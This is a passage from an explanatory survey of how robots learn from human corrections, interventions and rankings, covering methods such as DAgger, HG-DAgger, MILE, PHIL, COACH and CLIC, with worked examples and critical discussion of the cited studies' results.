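The first term is the ordinary comparison between the corrected and the original segment. The second compares the corrected segment with distorted copies of itself, which again treats the correction as the best possible path for this part of the task. If the person pushed the mug down to 25 centimetres but wanted it at 10, many of the copies that run lower than 25 are better than the person's path, but the robot labels them as worse.

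The method treats demonstrations the same way as corrections, comparing each one with distorted copies. When the person ranks paths that the robot has performed, the method uses only the ranked pairs and adds no distorted copies, because the top-ranked path may still be poor. The total loss is the sum of the losses for corrections, demonstrations and rankings. Mehta and Losey train three networks on the same data. When the networks rank two paths differently, the robot can perform both and ask the person to choose.

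An optimiser searches for the path between a given start and goal that has the highest learned reward. This avoids reinforcement learning, whose trial and error can be slow and dangerous close to a person.

Mehta and Losey first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to carry coffee close to a table or away from a laptop. Each version of the method received six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings led to lower regret than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, which Mehta and Losey attribute to the robot updating its behaviour between corrections but receiving all the demonstrations before its first update.

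A second simulation compared the network with two feature-based methods, Jain and colleagues' coactive update and Bobu and colleagues' method for teaching missing features. Each method received one full demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot knew all the relevant features, the network did no better than the older methods and sometimes worse. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, the network had lower regret than both on two of the three tasks. When the robot knew no features, the network beat both on all three. Learning rewards from scratch ignores useful knowledge when the features are right, so it helps most when the designer has left something out.

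The user study involved 15 people in three groups of five. One group taught an arm to carry a cup close to a table, another taught it to keep its distance from the user, and the third taught it to scoop and pour. Everyone worked with four learning methods and gave each one six inputs:

| Method | Inputs from each person |
|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey's method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 rankings |
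| Behaviour cloning | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations | 6 demonstrations |
| A method developed for Atari games | 2 demonstrations, 4 rankings |

Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than the last two methods on all three tasks. Compared with behaviour cloning, its regret was significantly lower only on the task of keeping away from the user. Participants rated it as the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to teach, and their preference for it over behaviour cloning could be due to chance. It took about 10 minutes, while the two methods that used reinforcement learning took more than 15, and this difference may have affected the ratings.

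The study doesn't show how much the corrections contributed. People could also have corrected the robot when it was trained with behaviour cloning, but after two demonstrations it was still so far from doing the task that they chose to demonstrate the whole motion again. This suggests that corrections become practical only once the agent is roughly competent.

### Fitting β for each kind of feedback

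Mehta and Losey's loss treats all three kinds of feedback as equally reliable. But a person who can easily choose the better of two clips may still struggle to steer a robot arm, so corrections might need a lower β than comparisons. With one kind of feedback, a reward network can often make up for a wrong β by rescaling its scores, since doubling β and halving every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Rescaling can't make up for using the same β on two kinds of feedback that need different values, because it changes the scores for both by the same factor.

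*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests whether it helps to measure β for each kind of feedback. In a calibration phase, the person pursues a reward that the researchers have chosen. Because the robot is given this reward, it can find the β that makes the person's responses most probable, then use that β to learn a reward it hasn't been given.

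Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose a robot starts with even odds between the true reward and its opposite, and the person accidentally picks an option worth 1 less than the alternative. If the robot assumes β = 1, its belief in the true reward falls to 27%. If it assumes β = 5, the belief falls to 0.7%. If the person had chosen correctly, the belief would have risen to 73% or 99.3%, so a low β would only have made the robot learn more slowly. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person chooses badly, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, and that when the person is perfect, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes.

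Simulated people moved through small grid worlds with coloured cells, giving demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. For each kind of feedback, the robot fitted β from five responses to each of four known rewards. It then learned an unknown reward from five more responses. With very noisy people, the fitted value led to much lower regret than the usual default of 1 and almost matched the true β.

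Fitting β also helped with some systematic errors, such as demonstrators caring only about immediate rewards. It didn't help when demonstrators were too optimistic about the results of their actions, because no single noise level describes that bias.

The fitted β can also help the robot choose which type of feedback to request. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, but comparisons were more informative from unreliable people, even when β was the same for both types of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator has many uninformative options to choose from, whereas a comparison offers only two options, which the robot can select to reduce its uncertainty. Corrections might similarly become less informative when the person is unreliable, but the study didn't test them.

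They ran a small study in which seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparisons without that handicap. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request.

An engineer could calibrate corrections by showing people a target path and asking them to push the arm onto it. The result might be too optimistic, because people who have just seen the target don't have to work out what they want. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when a good estimate isn't available.

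### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared corrections with other kinds of feedback on a much larger scale, using the conversion described above. They used ten simulated environments: six in which a body learns to walk, hop or swim, one in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and three highway driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, they built datasets of 10,000 items, mostly from segments of up to 50 steps.

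| Feedback | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | They divided the range of segment returns into ten equal bands, scored 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher return wins, and near-ties are left out |
| Demonstration | An expert policy's segment beats one from a random policy |
| Correction | An expert policy's segment beats the original from the same starting state |
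| Description | A group of similar states and actions receives its average reward |
| Descriptive preference | The group with the higher average reward beats another group |

Each original segment came from a policy at some stage of its training. To make a correction, the software returned the simulator to its saved state from the start of the segment and let each of four expert policies act for the length of the segment. It kept the expert run with the highest discounted return, and stored it with the original as a pair only if its return was higher. This filter ensures that each correction is an improvement according to the true reward, but it would also remove a good correction that receives less reward during the segment and more after it ends.

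Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train new agents. All six kinds of feedback, including corrections, produced usable rewards. In three of the environments, some kinds of feedback led to agents as good as the experts. In others, such as two of the walking and swimming tasks, agents did much worse than those trained with the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, though they may be hard to collect from people.

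Rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other types of feedback. Metz and colleagues attribute this to these two types' reliance on expert policies, since the software derived the other labels directly from the true reward. The model may have partly learned to recognise expert behaviour, because the expert's segment was preferred in every pair. This would be the simulated equivalent of preferring human-like motion, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

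On the humanoid walking task, agents came close to expert performance even with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward. On a four-legged walking task, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. A reward can differ from the true one in many places and still guide an agent towards good behaviour. Checking a reward model's accuracy on stored segments is therefore a poor substitute for training an agent with it.

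The researchers then added errors. For corrections, they added random noise to the returns and reversed the label whenever the noise changed which return was higher, so labels flipped most often for pairs with similar returns. More noise generally made the reward models less accurate, but a moderate amount sometimes improved the agents trained on them, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that noise keeps the model from giving too much weight to tiny differences, so it relies on pairs where one segment is clearly better.

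Corrections gave the worst results of five kinds of feedback in an early trial on a simulated running robot, in which the reward model learned from single steps instead of segments. Averaging the reward models from two kinds of feedback always beat using either model alone when neither kind was corrections. In the main experiments, averaging all six models matched the best single kind on the same robot, but did no better than a single kind did on average on a two-legged walker.

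All of this feedback was simulated. The simulated corrector already had a policy that could do the task, and it attempted to correct every segment, with no effect of fatigue. A person would need 83 hours to make 10,000 corrections at 30 seconds each, and Wang and Fitzgerald's dataset contains only 876. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, agents trained on every type of feedback performed worse, although those trained on comparisons declined relatively little.

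### Pairing the robot's prediction with the person's action

When a person takes over a real robot, the system can store only the robot's predicted actions, not an original segment. Many current robot policies predict a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk. The system can pair this chunk with what the person did instead.

Two recent methods also show the person the robot's predicted motion so that they can intervene before a mistake happens. Cai, Peng and Zhou introduced the earlier one, Predictive Preference Learning, in 2025, and *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The method applies the preference shown in an intervention to states the robot is predicted to reach later. For example, if a driver steers away from a barrier 20 metres ahead, the method can also label steering away as preferred at the predicted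 positions 15 and 10 metres from the barrier, which the car never reached. This produces more training data from each intervention, but the driver never saw those later states, so the labels become less certain further ahead. Cai and colleagues worked with simulated driving and robot manipulation.

Jiang and colleagues' own system, PHIL, controls a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that shows the gripper's predicted path for the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds, overlaid on the workspace. The policy makes a new prediction every half second. If the path looks wrong, the operator holds a trigger and steers the arm with a hand controller. The policy keeps predicting during the takeover, and the operator releases the trigger when the displayed path looks acceptable.

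Suppose a takeover lasts two seconds, and the policy makes predictions at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds into it. The operator accepts the last prediction by letting go, so the system discards it and pairs each of the other three with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same moment. The third set of actions continues for half a second after the release, so this "corrective" chunk includes some actions chosen by the policy.

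PHIL doesn't train a reward model. It applies the comparison directly to the policy, using the policy's ordinary imitation loss ℓ, which measures how poorly the policy reproduces a given chunk. With A⁺ for the executed chunk and A⁻ for the rejected prediction, the preference loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)] )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training makes the policy fit the corrective chunk better than the rejected one. It also continues to imitate the original demonstrations, so that the policy doesn't forget them.

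Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, cooking a carrot and putting a lemon in a drawer, with five correction episodes for each condition. When the starting policy was trained only on demonstrations of the task, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of trials on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, which clones the person's corrective actions. With X-VLA, a large pretrained robot policy that also takes instructions in words, PHIL succeeded in 76.9% and HG-DAgger in 57.8%.

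These comparisons change two things, because only PHIL's operator had the preview. A further test separates their effects, using the first policy, which had the fewest demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 25 trials, so each trial counts for 4 percentage points.

| Training method | Preview during corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | – | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
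| Cloning | No | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Preference loss | No | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Cloning | Yes | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Preference loss | Yes | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Cloning | In two of five episodes | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preference loss | In two of five episodes | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

The preference loss helped only when every correction came from an operator with the preview. When operators had no preview, it was never better than cloning. When the researchers mixed corrections made with and without the preview, the preference loss did worse than with either kind alone, and on the banana and towel tasks it did worse than using no corrections. Cloning on the mixed data averaged 52%, close to the 54% for the preference loss with previews.

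Jiang and colleagues don't explain the collapse. The loss depends only on how much better the policy fits the corrective chunk than the rejected one, so training can reduce it by worsening the fit to the rejected chunk without improving the fit to the corrective one. The mixed pairs may also have trained the policy toward conflicting actions, because late corrections often begin by moving back from a mistake, while early ones move straight on with the task.

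In a separate test, the researchers counted unnecessary recovery movements in successful trials, such as backing away from an object when nothing had gone wrong. Policies cloned from corrections without a preview made 214 of these movements in 120 trials, while policies cloned from previewed corrections made 21. The policies cloned without previews had copied the way people fix mistakes, even when there was no mistake to fix.

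## What the timing of an intervention reveals

In the earlier logging example, the person pushed the mug down 3.2 seconds into the carry. Most methods described so far learn from the push and ignore the 3.2 seconds before it, when the person watched and did nothing. But the person could have pushed at any time, so their waiting is weak evidence that the robot was doing well enough, and their pushing when they did is evidence that something had changed.

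Timing can also show which parts of a task are hard. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand back control once it is through. Lining up a peg with a hole is a typical bottleneck.

### Learning from the steps before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, consider a person supervising a self-driving rally car. They assume that the person regards some combinations of state and action as good enough, leaves the car alone while it stays among them, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The car learns a score Q(s, a) that works like a cost, and always picks the action with the lowest score. Each part of the log puts a constraint on this score:

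- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the steps well before the takeover, which the person accepted.
- Q(s, a) > B for the last steps before the takeover, which were bad.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each step of the takeover, where a is the person's action and a′ is any other action.

The threshold B can be any number, and Spencer and colleagues use 0. A broken constraint adds to the training loss in proportion to how badly it is broken. Suppose the car drives for 10 seconds before the person takes over, and the engineer labels the last 20% of that time, or two seconds, as bad. If Q is −0.3 at a step in those two seconds, that step adds 0.3 to the loss, and training raises Q for that step.

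The first moments of a takeover can also count as bad, because the car may already be skidding when the person takes the wheel. The system can still learn to copy what the person does in those moments. In a skid, braking might score 0.4 and accelerating 0.9, where higher is worse, so both are above the threshold for bad but braking is still the better choice.

HG-DAgger clones only the person's corrective actions, so a car learns how to get back from the edge of the track but not to stay away from it. Spencer and colleagues' first two constraints also teach the car to stay away. However, they only separate acceptable driving from unacceptable driving, so the car can't learn which of two acceptable lines the person prefers. The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), explains that Q also isn't a true value function, since it doesn't have to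 predict future reward.

In real and simulated driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control (a few hundred samples), not counting the time the expert spent watching.

### Modelling the decision to intervene

Spencer and colleagues treat leaving the good-enough region as the only reason to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, instead model how a person decides whether to intervene. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person who expects the robot to hit the jar will probably step in if it is glass, but may not if it is plastic. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on their mental model, meaning the probability they give to each action the robot might take.

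If a_h is the action the person would take themselves, the probability that they intervene is

P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Here Q is an ordinary value, so higher is better. E[Q(s, a_r)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is a threshold representing the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals 50% at zero. To get the overall probability of an intervention in a state, Korkmaz and Bıyık average this formula over the actions the person might take.

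Suppose c is 2, moving safely past the jar has a value of 0, and the person would always move safely.

| Jar | Expected chance of a hit | Value of a hit | Average value expected | Probability of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 40% | −10 | −4 | 98% |
| Plastic | 40% | −2 | −0.8 | 12% |
| Glass | 10% | −10 | −1 | 16% |

In the last row, the person probably does nothing because they trust the robot, even though they would hate to lose the jar. A robot that took their inaction as approval of whatever it did next could learn the wrong lesson.

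The robot isn't given Q, but Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person's actions follow the Boltzmann model. The difference in Q between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. If the person would steer away 60% of the time and go straight 3% of the time, the Q of steering away is higher by ln 20, or about 3. The robot can therefore learn a policy without learning Q.

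One method trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's mental model of the robot. Half of the loss measures how well the networks predict whether the person intervened at each step, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the person's corrective actions. Steps without an intervention therefore also change the policy, by reducing the advantage it gives to the person's action over the action the person expected from the robot. Mandlekar and colleagues' method and a later one called Sirius also use these steps, but they train the policy to copy the robot's own actions, with adjusted sample weights.

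Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of training, MILE was best or tied for best on all four. RLIF, which treats interventions as negative rewards, tied with it on the peg task. When training on the drawer and peg tasks ran for 20 rounds of one episode each, MILE matched the simulated expert's success rate within 10 rounds and then exceeded it. These tests favoured MILE, because the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene.

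The test on a real robot didn't have this advantage. A person supervised an arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The arm's initial policy couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three episodes each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved.

In another study, ten people supervised the same task and intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained directly to predict them, and better than always predicting no intervention. But the researchers had first shown each person three of the robot's attempts, which probably made their mental models of the robot more accurate than a newcomer's.

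Korkmaz and Bıyık also set the threshold c by hand for each task, from 3 for the spacecraft to 150 for the button, partly because the policies' log-probabilities have different scales. The threshold therefore doesn't measure how much effort an intervention takes, even though the formula suggests it does.

### Inferring the goal when a correction begins

A robot could respond sooner if it could tell where a person wanted to move it as soon as they grabbed it. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether the timing of a correction helps, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each person supervised a seven-jointed arm through 64 attempts to put blocks of four shapes and four colours into holes of the matching colour. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or missed the holes, and people could grab it and guide it at any time. The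 robot followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus, but participants believed that the robot was learning and that successful placements would earn them the bonus.

The researchers compared three ways of inferring the goal. The "where" model uses the position at which the person grabs the gripper and the direction and speed of their first movement. From these it predicts where they will let go, and then which goals fit that release point. The "when" model uses seven features of the robot's planned motion, such as whether the arm is heading towards a candidate goal and how directly. From these it estimates the probability that a person with that goal would intervene at that moment. The third model combines the two.

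Suppose the "where" evidence favours one of two goals by 60% to 40%. According to the "when" model, a correction at this moment has a probability of 5% if that goal is right and 2% if the other one is. The combined model raises the timing probability to the power 0.8 and the spatial one to the power 0.2, so the odds are

(5/2)^0.8 × (60/40)^0.2 ≈ 2.3

and its confidence in the first goal is about 69%.

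For corrections that began within the first 70, 80 or 90% of the planned motion, the combined model estimated the true range of successful placements significantly more accurately than either model alone. Including corrections from the last tenth of the motion made it do worse than the "where" model. Timing also added nothing once people had let go of the gripper, since they usually released it very close to the goal.

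This limits the practical benefit, because people often waited until the end. In a later analysis of the same dataset, only 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, began within the first 90% of the motion.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also found that all seven features together predicted the timing of corrections better than the robot's path efficiency did alone. They conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the motion as well as its current state. But both versions of their predictor had access to the history, so this comparison shows only that the extra features were useful.

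### Turning the lead-up into comparisons

Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 corrections to test how the timing of an intervention could be used to get comparisons for a value function. For behaviour after the intervention, they used the corrected-over-planned pairs described earlier, in both the whole-path and 30-point versions. They also tested two hypotheses about behaviour before the intervention.

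An algorithm can make one of two assumptions about what happens before a person intervenes. The first is that the person's opinion of the robot declines steadily until they step in, so each moment has a lower value than the one before. The second is that the robot at first seems to be making progress, so the value of each moment rises to a peak and then drops. Nobody records when the peak occurs, so the algorithm alternates between guessing the peak in each trajectory and retraining the value function with those guesses.

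Under either hypothesis, the algorithm can compare each moment with its neighbours only or with every other moment. Ten seconds of motion, recorded ten times a second, gives 99 neighbouring pairs but 4,950 pairs in total, so the researchers used a random sample of pairs for the second option.

People's true values could not be observed, so each value function was judged by two tests. In goal inference, the algorithm evaluates how well the expected comparisons hold for candidate goals spaced one centimetre apart across a 40 by 60 centimetre area. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a target distribution centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. In correction forecasting, a second network uses up to ten seconds of past values to predict how soon the person will step in.

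The table shows average results for neural-network value functions during model selection. Lower is better in both columns. The forecasting figures are for the best of three training settings.

| Comparisons used for training | Goal inference (divergence) | Forecasting error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected over planned, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected over planned, 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 |
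| Steady decline, neighbouring moments | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Steady decline, all pairs | 0.216 | 1.14 |
| Peak then drop, neighbouring moments | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| Peak then drop, all pairs | 0.500 | 1.20 |

Value functions that were weighted sums of features did much worse at goal inference, with divergences between 1.57 and 2.88.

Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the 30-point comparisons with steady decline, learning a separate value function from each. The combination had the lowest divergence in goal inference, though it wasn't significantly better than either part alone. Steady decline alone had the lowest forecasting error, though it wasn't significantly lower than the combination's.

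The combination did significantly better on both tests than an adapted version of MILE (p < 0.001). The researchers had replaced MILE's two policies with two value functions and estimated the robot's expected behaviour from sampled next states. MILE was designed to improve a policy, which this study didn't test. On people whose corrections weren't in the training data, the adapted version became significantly worse at goal inference, while the combination maintained its performance on both tests.

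The researchers shuffled each sequence of past values to check whether the order of events mattered. Forecasts became significantly worse for every model except the one trained on 30-point comparisons. This is better evidence that history matters than the earlier feature comparison, but it doesn't show that people's opinions really decline. A value function trained to fall at every step can track elapsed time, which would help predict when a correction is coming whatever the person was thinking.

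The tests have other limits. The researchers trained the value functions using the true goals, so success at goal inference partly reflects what the training directly optimised. Every trajectory in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the network only had to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would. No robot has yet used these values to choose its actions.

### Late, missing and unnecessary interventions

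All of these methods assume that the timing of an intervention is consistently related to the robot's behaviour. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people and the same block-placing task. The robot's plan would succeed in 75% of trials for half of them and in only 25% for the other half. People corrected the better robot earlier when it moved in an efficient or easily readable way, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later.

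| | Robot with 25% success | Robot with 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before a correction, efficient motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Planned failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The study had only ten people for each combination of success rate and motion style. Its timing analysis also treated corrections from the same person as independent, which may have made the differences look more certain than they are.

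These rates can also be used to estimate how often a trial left uncorrected would have failed. Over 64 trials, a typical participant would have left about 21 of the poor robot's trials uncorrected, and about five of those, or a quarter, would have been failures. For the good robot, the share would have been about 1%. Wang and colleagues report different shares, 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, and therefore advise putting less trust in a lack of intervention when the robot is competent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the other rates in the paper, which support putting more trust in it.

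People also need time to react. If someone takes half a second to grab the arm after noticing a problem, a log with ten records a second contains about five steps from that delay. MILE has no term for the delay, so it treats those steps as acceptable to the person. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge a related problem, that people sometimes wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking over.

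Spencer and colleagues' method can allow for a person's delay in reacting by labelling the last part of the robot's motion as bad, but the engineer has to choose how much to label. If the label always covers the last 20%, it covers two seconds of a 10-second drive and 12 seconds of a one-minute drive, even though the driver doesn't react more slowly on the longer drive.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald's timing model learns from the moments when people grabbed the arm, so its predictions include their typical delay. It also averages its probabilities over a 1.2-second window, so small differences in reaction time matter less. Wang and Fitzgerald's value functions have no explicit term for delay. The assumption of steady decline still gives the right comparisons if the robot's behaviour keeps getting worse while the person reacts, but not if the robot starts to recover before the person reaches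 it.

None of the four methods gives each person their own threshold for stepping in, so a patient supervisor and an impatient one can seem to disagree about the task when they differ only in how long they wait before intervening.

Unnecessary interventions are a particular problem for the steady-decline rule. Suppose the arm is carrying a red block straight to the red hole, and a nervous supervisor grabs the arm after 12 seconds. The rule then produces 119 comparisons between neighbouring states, each of which ranks the later state as worse even though the arm was closer to the correct hole.

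## Training the policy directly on corrected actions

Behaviour cloning can also train a robot to copy what the person did during a takeover, without using the takeover's timing. Most cloned policies learn from demonstrations, but corrections have the advantage of starting in states that the robot reached by itself. User-edited text has the same advantage for fine-tuning a language model, since each edit starts from the model's own draft.

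### How a cloned policy's errors compound

Suppose a person demonstrates the mug-carrying motion well twenty times. All the recorded states then lie close to a good path. A policy cloned from these demonstrations may copy the person almost perfectly and still drift a few centimetres to one side. None of the demonstrations passed through that spot, so the policy's next action may take the mug even further off course.

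A policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states an expert visits can average as many as T²ε mistakes when it acts by itself for T steps (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). For example, one mistake might take the policy into unfamiliar states, where it gets every later action wrong too. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would then average about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple the mistakes. If it recovered at once from every mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

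More demonstrations may not improve a cloned policy. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that the kart could fall off at any point. Adding more laps by a human expert didn't improve the policy, because the laps were all very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

### The DAgger loop

Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to ask the expert about the states that the policy reaches:

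1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on those states and actions.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

An untrained policy can waste a round in states that a better policy would never visit. DAgger can therefore choose at random, at every step, whether the robot carries out the expert's action or the policy's, with the probability of choosing the expert's action decreasing from round to round.

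After enough rounds, the best policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, if each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Here T is the number of steps in the task, ε is the error rate in the states visited during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. A driver on an open road can steer back within a few steps, so u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. At a cliff edge, u can be as large as T, so the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

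In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros. The player trained by cloning often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from further away, so the data had no examples of starting right beside one. The player trained with DAgger reached these positions during training and learned to get out of them. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Unlike a person, it could label thousands of states without getting tired or needing to feel the controls.

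### Letting the person decide when to take over

People find it hard to label actions for a vehicle they aren't driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. If the policy is driving, the person's steering has no effect, so they get no feedback. If control switches randomly between the person and the policy, the car responds to the person only some of the time, which feels like a delay and can make them overcorrect. Both setups are also risky because they let a half-trained policy control the car.

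In HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, the person replaces the coin. The action carried out is

a = g · a_person + (1 − g) · a_policy

where g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. They take over when they judge the state unsafe, steer back to safety without interruption, and then return control to the policy. The system records labels only while g is 1, and retrains the policy after each round on the original demonstrations and all the recoveries so far. DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it assumes a label for every state the policy visits.

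Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger and DAgger with cloning on a two-lane road, where a car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others. DAgger's results became erratic in later rounds, when the policy controlled the car more of the time. The researchers suspect that the apparent delay made the driver's labels worse.

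Kelly and colleagues then tested each method in a real car, with a safety driver, on the same five layouts of simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They treat these results only as a reason for further testing, since they had little data from the car.

HG-DAgger also uses the takeovers to identify states where the policy may be unsafe. It trains several networks as one policy and measures how much their actions differ, which tends to be more in unfamiliar states. It then sets a threshold at the average difference during the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy's collision rate was 12 times higher when it started in states above the threshold than in states below it.

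HG-DAgger is unsuitable when people can't recognise danger and react quickly. It also copies whatever they do, including clumsy steering. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) offsets this by also training on a rough task reward.

### Learning from "more" and "less"

Some people can see that a robot should turn more sharply but couldn't steer it themselves. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar designed COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) for them, and presented it in *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* (2019). The person watches the robot and signals only that an action should increase or decrease. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

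1. In state s, the policy chooses an action a, such as a steering angle.
2. The person signals h, which is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less".
3. The algorithm adds a step of size e in that direction to get a target, a + e·h.
4. It trains the policy to reduce the squared distance between its action in state s and the target.

Suppose the best action is 0.5, the policy starts at 0 and the step is 0.2. If each update moves the policy all the way to its target, a person who says "more" three times moves it to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6. The person then says "less", which moves it back to 0.4, and the policy keeps jumping between 0.4 and 0.6. The original COACH reduces this problem by adapting the step size to earlier feedback in similar states. It also accounts for the delay in people's reactions.

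The original policy was a weighted sum of hand-designed functions of the state. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced it with a neural network and called the result D-COACH. They tested it on two simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a racing car) and on a real robot. D-COACH learned the simulated tasks faster than deep reinforcement learning did.

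D-COACH stores corrections in a replay buffer, because training a network on one correction at a time would use each only once and could overwrite what it had learned from others. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the network trains first on each new correction alone, so the person sees an immediate effect, and then on a random batch from the buffer. When the robot's input is camera images, a few corrections aren't enough to learn both what matters in an image and how to act on it. The 2019 system therefore trains the image-processing layers on demonstrations before using corrections to teach the policy.

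### When old corrections become wrong

Replaying old corrections can make the policy worse. In the example with a best action of 0.5, the first "more" stores a target of 0.2, which is an improvement on 0. But once the policy has reached 0.4, replaying that correction pulls it back towards 0.2, even though the person would say "more" again if they saw the robot choose 0.2.

Suppose the buffer keeps every correction for this state, and the policy trains on them until it settles at the average of the stored targets. After the first "more", it settles at 0.2. The second correction stores a target of 0.4, but the policy only reaches 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4. The next four corrections take it to about 0.37, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.49. The person has to say "more" six times to get close to 0.5, while two corrections were enough to reach 0.4 without a buffer.

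D-COACH keeps only a small buffer of recent corrections, so stale targets soon disappear. But *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy then overfits to the latest trajectories and learns less from each correction. A later version, BD-COACH, trains a second network to predict which direction the person would signal for a given state and action, then uses this prediction to compute a new target from the policy's current action. For example, if the current action is 0.4 and the network predicts "more", the new target would be 0.6. This works only if the network can correctly predict the action at which the person would switch from "more" to "less".

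### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

Li and colleagues' method, CLIC, solves the problem by changing what the correction means. In CLIC, saying "more" at 0 means only that the right action is closer to 0.2 than to 0, not that it is 0.2. Every action above 0.1 meets this condition, including 0.4 and 0.5, so replaying the correction doesn't pull the policy back.

| Policy's action | Signal | Target in COACH | Acceptable actions |
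|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More | 0.2 | 0.1 and above |
| 0.2 | More | 0.4 | 0.3 and above |
| 0.4 | More | 0.6 | 0.5 and above |
| 0.6 | Less | 0.4 | 0.5 and below |

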